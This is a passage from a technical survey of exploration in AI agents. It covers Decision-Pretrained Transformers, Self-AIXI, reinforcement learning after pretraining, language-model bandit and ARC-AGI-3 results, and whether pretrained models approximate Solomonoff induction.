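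DPT was also tested in a dark room of 10 by 10 squares, where an agent gets a reward only for standing on an invisible goal. Given records of random exploration for a new goal, which had an average total reward of 1.1 each, DPT produced policies that earned 61.5. It also solved new rooms from scratch faster on average than Algorithm Distillation. Its main drawback is that training requires the correct actions, though using another trained agent's actions instead worked almost as well.

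### Experiments learned from a record

A learner can pick up exploration from an expert's record if the expert also had to find things out. This is why Lampinen and colleagues succeeded with pure imitation, despite the general obstacle Ortega and colleagues had described. Lampinen's expert tested the variables in an order that did not depend on hidden knowledge, and based its later choices on results the learner could also see.

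Lampinen and colleagues tried a harder version of their causal task with ten variables. Only five mattered in any episode, and a cue showed which five. The expert tested only those. The researchers left some groups of five out of the training records. When the trained agent met these groups, it tested each relevant variable once and left the others alone, so it had learned a rule for choosing experiments rather than a list of experiments to repeat.

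Another task used objects that differed in color, shape and texture. In each episode, picking the odd one out by one of these features gave a reward, and the agent had to discover which feature it was. The agent could change an object to make it unique in one feature, then pick it up to see whether a reward followed. After three such trials, it had to choose among new objects that it could not change. The imitator learned to do this from recorded images and actions. In training, at most two of the features came in a harder arrangement at the same time, but the imitator still succeeded when all three did.

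Agents mastered the task much more readily when they also learned to predict sentences explaining each result. In a separate experiment, every rewarded object was unique in color, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about one feature, either shape or texture, later chose objects by that feature. The explanations supplied causal information that the actions and rewards did not contain.

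Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could find the third feature by experiment and use it, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well on the first two features. The result shows that next-word prediction can teach a model enough to continue a pattern of experiments in a new case, but not that the model would start experimenting without such a prompt.

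### An agent that predicts itself

In all these methods, the model predicts someone else's actions, but Self-AIXI, introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023), predicts its own. AIXI has to work out the best action for every future it considers. With two actions and two possible percepts per step, a plan of 20 steps covers about a trillion futures. Self-AIXI predicts which actions it will take later instead of searching for the best ones.

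It keeps two mixtures. The first, ξ, is AIXI's mixture over environments. The second, ζ, is a mixture over policies, which it updates on its own past actions:

```
ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · π(a | h)
```

where ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π after history h. For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the value of taking that action now and then behaving as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Each choice is therefore at least as good as the predicted behavior, by its own estimate, and the choice becomes new data for ζ. As ζ learns to predict the improved behavior, the next choice can improve on that. Self-AIXI does treat its actions as evidence, but only about its own policy. Only percepts change the weights of the environments, so self-delusion does not arise.

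Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, provided Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that no untried action leads to situations where the agent would fall further short of AIXI than it does on its own path. They conjecture that this condition holds outside exotic cases.

The panel shows what the assumption has to rule out. Let p be 0.02 and γ be 0.99, so that AIXI presses B. Suppose ζ contains two policies that both press A, apart from equally rare slips, until B has given a reward. After that, one policy stays with B and the other returns to A. If the first has a weight of 0.4, Self-AIXI values a press of B at 0.4992 and a press of A at 0.5, so it presses A. AIXI values a press of B at 0.5051 because it expects to stay with B after a reward. Self-AIXI would also stay with B after a reward, but pressing A gives ζ no evidence of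 this, so the weights don't change. The gap between on-policy and off-policy knowledge therefore also appears in the agent's model of itself. This example gives some support to Kim and Lee's objection to the convergence proof.

Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of the two agents in five environments. The self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in the other two, so predicting its own actions can be a good use of an agent's limited computing power. But self-prediction gives the agent no additional reason to explore, and an agent that converges to AIXI stops exploring when AIXI would.

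### Reinforcement learning needs something to reinforce

Reinforcement learning after pretraining can reinforce only what the model produces in its own attempts. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing a solution. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%. When a batch contains no solution, the training procedure has nothing to reinforce unless it also rewards partial progress.

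Exploration can occur during training, when the procedure samples varied attempts, or after it, when the trained model takes informative actions in a task it has not met before. The first kind can produce the second. *Emergent Exploration*, a blog post, argues that an agent rewarded over long episodes in varied environments should learn to explore without a curiosity bonus, since a policy that never explores misses the best rewards. The post adds that training may never reach a policy that explores unless its designers build in some exploration, for example by rewarding the model for keeping its choices varied.

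Training on many panels, each lasting ten steps, shows the difficulty. With p at 0.3, the average totals are:

| Policy | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Press A every time | 5.0 |
| Press B once, then always A | 4.8 |
| Press B once, then the better button | 6.15 |

A model that tries B and ignores the result does worse than one that never tries B, so training would discourage trying B before the model had learned to use the result. Pretraining can help by teaching both behaviors together, because its text contains many experiments followed by decisions based on their results.

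Reinforcement learning can also correct self-delusion. It trains the model on its own actions and what actually followed them, so an imitator that settles on A too early receives less reward than one that checks B. But some sampled attempts must check B, or there will be no better attempt to compare the others with.

### Does pretraining pay for exploration or confine it?

*The Era of Exploration* (Jiang, 2025) describes the resources used in pretraining as an upfront "exploration tax". A vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶ strings of ten tokens, and almost none of them answers any given question. A model that started by generating random text would hardly ever produce anything worth rewarding. Pretraining makes sensible continuations probable, so sampling can find many correct solutions.

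Jiang supports this view by observing that small models often reason much better after training on reasoning text written by a larger model. Jiang argues that the small models must already have had the capacity to reason but lacked a good enough distribution to sample from, which the larger model's text supplied. Jiang also acknowledges that a model's attempts stay close to what pretraining made probable, so further progress requires going beyond that.

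Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that that drawback justifies changing the first stage of training. They compare today's language models with AlphaGo, which learned from human games of Go before reinforcement learning. Its successor AlphaZero learned from reward alone and surpassed it. AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in other ways too, so they ran a controlled comparison on a 9-by-9 board.

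One agent learned only from reward, while the others started by imitating games by the top 100 players. Some of these then went through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting behavior. Developers often use this penalty on language models to keep them from earning reward with meaningless text.

| Opponent of the agent trained only on reward | Win rate of that agent |
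|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with penalty 0.1 | 66% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with penalty 0.5 | 92% |

The penalty explains much of this pattern. For a single choice y with reward r(y), starting probability π₀(y) and penalty coefficient β (beta), the policy that best balances reward and penalty is

```
π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β )
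```

Suppose only one choice earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and the rewarded choice starts with a probability of one in a million. Its probability rises to about 2% with β at 0.1, but only to about seven in a million with β at 0.5. A choice that starts at zero stays there. These figures illustrate how a penalty can preserve the limits of the original data, though they are only an illustration because a game of Go involves many moves. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty and with unlimited training, both methods could reach the same optimal policy.

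An untrained agent can also learn from reward much more easily in Go than in language. Even when both players move at random, the game ends with a winner, so every game provides a reward to learn from. Han and colleagues agree that learning a full natural language from reward alone is currently infeasible. The Go result therefore shows that imitation can hold back later learning, but not that language models could do without imitation.

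### Adding abilities or selecting them

Their second experiment used Qwen 1.5B, a small pretrained language model. The model had to pick, from several options, a vector at right angles to a given one.

| Training | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 88% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 94% | 93% |
| Imitation of bare answers, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 80% |

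The model in the last row had learned to answer without intermediate steps. It therefore produced no step-by-step reasoning for reinforcement learning to strengthen, and its accuracy on new problems ended lower than it started. This is good evidence that one stage of training can remove behavior that the next stage needs. It is weaker evidence against pretraining in general, because the most successful model was also pretrained, and the harm came from imitating answers without the reasoning behind them.

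The original model already solved most of the problems, so reinforcement learning may have raised its score from 89% to 93% only by making its better methods more reliable. The rise does not show that training added a new ability. The Go agent is a clearer case of training adding one, since it started with no skill and ended up beating an imitator of strong human players every time.

Whether training adds new behavior or only selects from existing behavior also depends on how the task gives reward. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, and the model takes each with probability 1/1,000. If only the complete solution earns a reward, the model is rewarded about once in a million attempts. If the first step also earns a reward, training can make that step common, and the second step then appears about once in a thousand attempts. An active learner opens the combination lock in the same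 way, one position at a time. Training has only selected from what the model sampled at each stage, but the result is a solution that the original model would almost never have produced.

Jiang recommends more exploration during training, both by choosing more varied tasks and by searching each task more cleverly. In video games that generate new levels, Jiang and coauthors found that a stronger exploration method could double an existing algorithm's performance on levels it had not seen. But Jiang reports few such successes with language models, whose exploration in 2025 consisted mostly of sampling with some added randomness. Han and colleagues instead propose starting with reward-based training on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary, where chance successes are common, and then transferring the reasoning to language. They concede that a narrow set of artificial tasks could limit exploration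 as human text does.

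## How well language models explore in tests

The simplest tests of whether a language model explores use bandits like the two-button panel. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) described a bandit in a prompt to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and reported the result of each press. In the harder version, the best of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40% of the time.

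A greedy player, which presses each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average reward, permanently abandons the best button in about 35% of games. The best button gives nothing on its first press 40% of the time, and in 87% of those cases at least one other button has given a reward. That other button's average can fall but never reaches zero, so the player never goes back to the best button, whose average is still zero.

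Many of the language models' runs went the same way. In others, the model pressed all the buttons almost equally often and never used what it had learned. Only one setup explored satisfactorily. It used GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, and software outside the model kept a running summary of each button's press count and average reward. Setups with step-by-step reasoning but no such summary did not explore satisfactorily.

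*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports similar greed in Google's Gemma 2 models. In one test, the researchers asked a model to apply a standard rule that adds a bonus for rarely pressed buttons. The model worked through the rule correctly 87% of the time. When it did, it still pressed the button with the best average so far 58% of the time, and the button the rule recommended only 21% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning made it explore more.

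### Combining elements and testing causes

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared models with people in Little Alchemy 2, an open-ended game in which players combine elements such as water and earth to discover new ones. Most models discovered fewer elements than people, but o1, an early reasoning model, discovered more. The weaker models mainly chose elements they had rarely tried, while people also considered which elements were likely to lead to many further combinations.

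Causal puzzles test whether a model can design an experiment. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted a task that psychologists use with children. The player puts objects on a machine, sees whether it switches on, and must work out which objects matter. In one version, any one of these objects is enough to switch the machine on, while in the other, all of them are needed. Models did well on the first version but struggled with the second, even when the evidence was equally strong, and adults have a similar bias.

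The second version needs a different experiment. If the machine needs two particular objects out of four, testing them one at a time gives four identical failures. Putting all four on and then removing one at a time shows which two it needs. GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by having the model list possible explanations and eliminate those the results contradicted.

All these models are now old. Current models have faced a larger test of exploration, in which they must discover the goal as well as the rules.

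### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 small video games that no player has seen before. In the foundation's two earlier tests, the test-taker saw worked examples of a visual puzzle and had to find the rule behind them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls these measures of "passive fluid intelligence". In ARC-AGI-3, players have to produce their own examples by acting.

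The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, though not every game offers all of these. Nothing changes between turns, so speed doesn't matter. The model is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and things that pursue goals.

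Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction. Later levels combine rules that the player should have discovered earlier. Random play sometimes completes an introductory level, as it does once in 355 attempts in one game. The designers wanted random play to almost never complete the later levels, and they tested this by running up to a million random steps.

Twenty-five of the games are public. The foundation keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and have mostly different rules, so practice on the public ones should help less.

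### Scoring by the number of actions

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model completes it in a actions, then

```
level score = min( 1.15, h/a )²
```

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. The official test stops a model when it has used five times the baseline number of actions, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a five-level game, and the game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%, while one that finishes all five with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%.

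The count includes both the actions a model takes to discover the rules and those it takes to use them. It leaves out reasoning and tool calls, because these do not change the game. The score therefore measures how much experience a model needs, but not how much computation. It also doesn't isolate exploration, because a model that explores well can still score badly if it plans badly.

*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) states that "Humans score 100%". This means that ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished, not that a typical person finishes every game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

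### Failures of the early models

At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among frontier models, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%.

Much simpler systems had done better on a preview in 2025. A small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen won the preview competition with 12.58%. The runner-up, at 6.71%, built a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that connected them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as relying on wide search to find a winning sequence by chance. The preview had only three hidden games, so these scores are not directly comparable with those at launch.

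ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of two later models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by step 4 that one key rotated a container and had seen by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never combined the two by turning the container to paint the target pattern.

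The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout. When a new game slightly resembled a familiar one, a model could assume that all the familiar game's rules applied and waste actions testing things that the new game did not contain.

Winning a level could mislead a model. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The real rule involved pushing objects and matching shapes, but the first level could be won with the wrong theory. On the second level, the model decided to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. As with on-policy convergence, the theory was reliable only on the path the model had taken.

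The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes named the right one, but did not commit to it. In a game based on reflections, it identified the mirror effect but then went on considering other possibilities, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

AI coding tools first compared the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person then checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the official test, so its explanations come from separate runs in which it was encouraged to describe its thinking. The examples are therefore better evidence that these mistakes happened than of how often they happened.

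### Why memory mattered so much

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 7.78%. The result puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its staff traced much of the low score to the harness, the software that passes observations and actions between the model and the game.

The official harness kept the model's past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but discarded its private reasoning after every action. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit leaves room for at most 42 screens.

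The model had to interpret the game again at every turn, and it could lose both the result of an experiment and its reason for doing it. An agent like this has to gather the same information repeatedly. The external summary in the GPT-4 bandit test had solved a smaller version of this problem.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from earlier turns. The other, called compaction, replaced a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting its beginning. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from a better score, but both settings were ordinary features of its products.

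François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, considered such settings fair if they were available to all users and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reported that he also saw "a potential parity issue", because companies might use different settings. ARC Prize now reports separate scores for two setups. The standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer supplies.

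Scores are also hard to interpret when a harness was designed for the games. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model search its history with code. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that the model could read the screens and use the controls, and that a specialized harness may contain human insights that do not carry over to new games.

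### From 8% to 100% in four months

Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July with a score of 30.16%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on the semi-private games at each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

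| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning usually helped a great deal with the standard harness but made little difference with the adapter. One likely reason is that a model that remembers its earlier conclusions doesn't have to work them out again at each turn. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100 for the best standard run.

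Astra's success came from improvements in the model itself as well as better memory. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features, but it scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones.

Astra also learned from very little experience. In the adapter run at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once frontier models understood a game, they usually needed about as few actions as people did. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency, because it thought a machine that could solve the games might still need far more trial and error.

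Astra's notes partly show how it managed this. It invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of objects, what the controls did and the order in which it planned to use them. One note recorded a turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. In a separate test with a code interpreter, Astra wrote small programs to plan its moves. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

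That last program addresses the main failure of the earlier models. A failed prediction shows that the agent's theory is wrong and gives it a reason to investigate. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had carried its theory of the click into the second level without checking why it had won the first.

Other companies soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached that score with the provider adapter and got 70.3% with the standard harness. Combining the two sources gives the following picture:

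| Model | Standard harness | Higher reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The ranking depends on what memory the models have. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard conditions, where models have to rely on their own notes, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads when each can use its developer's memory features. ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. Although choosing what to write down is a real skill, a person playing the games doesn't forget every thought they don't write down. Results with the developers' memory features are therefore a better guide to how well a model can explore in ordinary use.

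### Good at puzzles, poor at games

Scores on the earlier ARC tests do not reliably predict how well a model explores. ARC Prize lists two models with almost the same results on the passive puzzles:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Both models can find a rule from examples someone else has chosen, but only Sonnet 5.5 did well when it had to act to discover the rule. ARC Prize's list doesn't show which harness produced each score, so different memory features might explain some of the gap. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because GPT-6 Astra always scored at least 17.5% with the standard harness.

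### What smaller models can do

The ARC Prize competition requires agents to run offline on limited hardware, which rules out the largest commercial models. Its results show more clearly how people build exploring agents, because the winners must publish their work.

At the end of June, the leading entry was The Duck, from the team Tufa Labs. It used an open model with 27 billion parameters, which played by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize's *ARC Prize 2026: ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* reports that the team's hand-made tools lowered the score, and that the model did better when it improvised. The second-placed agent had a few built-in rules for exploration. It preferred to click on small, unusually colored shapes that looked like buttons, and stopped clicking on a type of object that had never responded. The third-placed agent had an optional feature for choosing among several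 candidate actions, but this was switched off in its best run.

By December, the scores were much higher. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, although nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, another entrant, Frieder (2026), reports 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking. Frieder's agent ran on a single graphics card for nine hours.

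Frieder's agent tests a hypothesis about a game with a short batch of actions, then records in files the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out, and scripts it may reuse. The files survive when the model's input fills up and has to be cleared, and they keep the agent from repeating an experiment. The agent explores by reasoning about what is still unknown and has no separate, learned policy for exploration. Nobody trained its weights on the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single one.

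### What the games leave untested

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out much of what makes exploration hard because its games are deterministic, so one observation can settle a question. In the bandit test at the start of this section, an agent would need to press each of two buttons about 33 times to tell a 60% chance of reward from a 40% chance with 95% confidence. A model could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without being able to judge when it has seen enough noisy evidence.

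Mistakes in the games also do little harm. A model can undo many of them and can restart a failed level. On a level with a baseline of 50 actions, a model that uses ten extra actions on failed experiments still scores (50/60)², or 69%. It may lose a life in some games, but no error has lasting consequences outside the game. A policy of trying everything might score badly, but it would not destroy the agent, as it could in an environment with traps. The results are therefore not evidence that a model can identify which experiments are too dangerous to try.

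Every game also has a solution that people have found, so an agent that is stuck can safely assume that there is something left to discover. In research or business, an agent may have to decide whether a search is worth starting and when to give up. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have a narrow scope and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It does not claim that Astra's score shows general intelligence.

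The scoring rule does not penalize thinking, but Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, based on the 55 semi-private games. People received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's ability to finish in fewer actions would matter most where each action is slow or expensive, as in a laboratory experiment, and least where trying something is cheaper than thinking about it.

The scores also cannot show which part of a model's training taught it to explore. OpenAI attributes *GPT-6 Astra* to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so its success is not evidence about prediction training alone. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorizing solutions, but it may still have practiced on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could generate many such games, and suggests that something similar may have happened with the earlier tests.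 For example, Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colors while solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test.

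## Could a prediction-trained model behave like AIXI?

GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games does not settle how closely a trained model can resemble AIXI. AIXI predicts any computable environment, plans by comparing all possible courses of action, values information for the reward it makes possible, and pursues a single reward for its whole life. Pretraining directly trains only prediction. Each ability therefore needs its own verdict, both for a model that developers have only pretrained and for one that has also gone through reinforcement learning:

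| Ability | Pretraining alone | Reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prediction | Roughly, for sources that resemble the training text | No longer the target of training; outputs become choices instead of forecasts |
| Planning | Continues the kinds of plans that people write, but does not select the best | Improves where planning raises the training reward |
| Valuing information | Only by imitating people who experimented | Grows where a discovery pays off before the episode ends |
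| Pursuing one reward over a long horizon | No | In part, since training uses many rewards and limited episodes |

### Training a network on random programs

A network that minimizes log loss on sequences from many sources learns to predict with a mixture of those sources. If source ν supplies a share w(ν) of the training sequences, no predictor has a lower average loss than the Bayesian mixture with weights w(ν). A network that came close to this mixture's loss would adapt to each new sequence through in-context learning, while its parameters stayed fixed. For the network to approximate Solomonoff induction, the sources should be random programs.

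Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Learning Universal Predictors*. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior M, but in principle it is simple to sample from it by feeding coin flips to a universal computer and recording what it prints. Some programs never stop, so the researchers cut each one off after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. They also changed the probabilities of the programs, which raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. Such a change amounts to choosing a different universal computer, and they proved that it preserves universality under mild conditions, mainly that every possible beginning of a program keeps a probability above zero.

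Larger networks predicted the programs' outputs better. All of them had a lower loss than an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, which the researchers calculated from the programs themselves. That bound is loose, so this result doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal. Another experiment compared networks directly with an optimal predictor, using sources in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. A known algorithm makes the best possible predictions for these sources, and the largest transformer and the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, both matched it.

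Transformers trained on program outputs also gained a little accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But when Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers on 256-symbol sequences from the bit sources or the 15 tasks, the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols. Solomonoff induction gets better as a sequence grows, so the transformers clearly depart from it.

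Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, used random neural networks in place of random programs. Each network turned random characters into a partly regular sequence, and another random network could then add more structure. A transformer trained on about 20 million of these sequences, and on no human writing, predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code substantially better than a Markov model fitted to the same context, which forecasts each character from the last few.

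On most of the artificial test data, the Markov model did better than the transformer. One test used a series of blocks, each with six random bits followed by the same six in reverse. An ideal predictor needs half a bit per character on this data, but the transformer did not solve the task. Bloem concedes that "universal" is a slight overstatement.

Bloem also proves that repeated passes through random networks can imitate a universal computer, one step per pass. Each step multiplies the guaranteed weight by the probability of drawing the right network. If that probability were one in a million, imitating 1,000 steps would add about 20,000 bits to the bound on the predictor's total loss. The theorem holds for any number of steps, but its guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful.

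Training on text seems to teach some of the same skill. OpenAI's GPT-2 models were trained on web pages, but they can also predict the outputs of random programs, written as 0s and 1s separated by commas. On 10,000 such outputs, they did far better than statistical models trained on similar data that used only the last few bits. A transformer trained on program outputs did only slightly better than GPT-2, but that transformer had about a tenth of the training that Grau-Moya and colleagues gave theirs. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones. Most of the outputs were short, and a model that detects repetition well may do well on many of them, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 does anything like weighing programs by their length.

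### A proof with the model built in

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove that, for all language models, training approximates the Solomonoff prior and next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction.

Their construction turns a language model into a set of programs. Each program contains a text x, which the model's own predictions have compressed, along with the number of decoding steps and a random seed. It restores x and then samples a continuation. Adding up 2^(−length) over all the seeds gives a quantity M̄(x). The Solomonoff prior counts these programs and many others, so

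```
M̄(x) ≤ M(x)
```

The better the model predicts x, the shorter the compressed text and the higher M̄(x).

This inequality bounds M̄ from one side only. Any computable predictor can compress text this way, so the inequality would also hold for a model that gave every token the same probability. A lower training loss moves M̄ toward M, but the argument doesn't show that M̄ gets close.

The inequality also doesn't ensure that M and M̄ make similar next-token predictions, because each prediction is a ratio of two string probabilities. If M gives a string a probability of 0.1 and the same string followed by a 1 a probability of 0.09, it predicts the 1 with 90% confidence. M̄ could give those strings probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, which both satisfy the inequality, and predict the 1 with 10% confidence. Wan and Mei show that M̄ makes nearly the same predictions as the language model, as expected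 since they built it from that model, but they assume that M makes nearly the same predictions as M̄.

They also leave the model's parameters out of the programs' length by building them into the universal computer. Parameters can take up billions of bits, so counting them would make M̄(x) extremely small. This is legitimate because the computer remains universal, but M is then defined relative to a computer that already contains the model. AIXI's dogmatic prior also came from this freedom to choose the computer.

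Wan and Mei found in experiments that a model classifies text better when its prompt contains examples it had been unsure about. This result is useful, but the idea that a learner gains more from uncertain cases is familiar from active learning and does not depend on Solomonoff induction.

Grau-Moya and colleagues are more cautious. They write that one could argue that in-context learning is a sign of "a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction". They also point out that training on text has an advantage, because people write about the tasks they care about, whereas a universal computer need not give those tasks a high probability.

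A better comparison would account for computing time. Solomonoff induction gives a program its full weight however long it runs, while a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, though it can do more by writing out intermediate steps. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) study speed priors, which give a low probability to anything that takes too long to compute. Their version can predict any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. A pretrained model may be closest to a speed prior that also favors the subjects people write about. This description is plausible, but no proof connects it to how language models are trained.

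### Small average errors and large rare ones

Even if a model did approximate Solomonoff induction closely on average, it could fail badly on a rare source. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average log loss over whole sequences is at most η bits above that of the ideal mixture. Its extra squared error is at most about η when averaged over sources in their training proportions, but can be about η/w(μ) for a single source μ with proportion w(μ). Under a universal prior, that is about η · 2^(K(μ)), which doubles with each additional bit of the source's complexity K(μ).

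Suppose that one training sequence in a million comes from a deterministic source of bits, with an opening that no other source produces. A flawed predictor gives each symbol a probability of one half at each of the 1,000 steps after this opening. The flaw adds 1,000 bits to the loss on one sequence in a million, or 0.001 bits per sequence on average, which a developer would hardly notice. On the rare source, the predictor's squared error adds up to 500, while the ideal mixture's total is at most 14.

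Li and Teng prove that such predictors exist, but not that training tends to produce them. If no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average total error grows no faster than log C + C · η. Their results suggest that extra training data on rare but important tasks would help, because it keeps C small.

AIXI also uses its predictor to choose actions, so rare prediction errors can matter in another way. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis to a planner that relies on an approximate mixture. Training loss doesn't constrain predictions about actions that the training policy never takes. A planner that maximizes predicted reward therefore tends to choose actions whose rewards the model overestimates, much as the passive Atari networks did.

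The rarity of a task and the rarity of an action can multiply. If one panel in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, and the training policy presses B on such a panel once in 1,000 times, errors in predicting the result of that press affect only one sequence in a million. This happens only if something the agent sees before the prediction reveals which kind of panel it has. If all panels look alike up to that point, the model must make the same forecast for all of them, and training on the common ones corrects the error.

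For total rewards between 0 and 1, Suwandi shows that the error in a policy's predicted value is at most

```
δ + √( c · η · (ln 2) / 2 )
```

where δ is the probability that the policy enters a situation more than c times as common under that policy as in training. If η is 0.001 bits and δ is zero, the bound is 0.06 for c = 10 and 0.59 for c = 1,000. In the second case, a plan with a predicted value of 0.8 could really be worth 0.21. Low loss on recorded text is therefore weak evidence that a planner could rely on the model.

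### When the predictor also predicts the agent

AIXI's hypotheses take actions as given, but a language model predicts the entire transcript, including the actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that plans with a universal predictor of whole transcripts.

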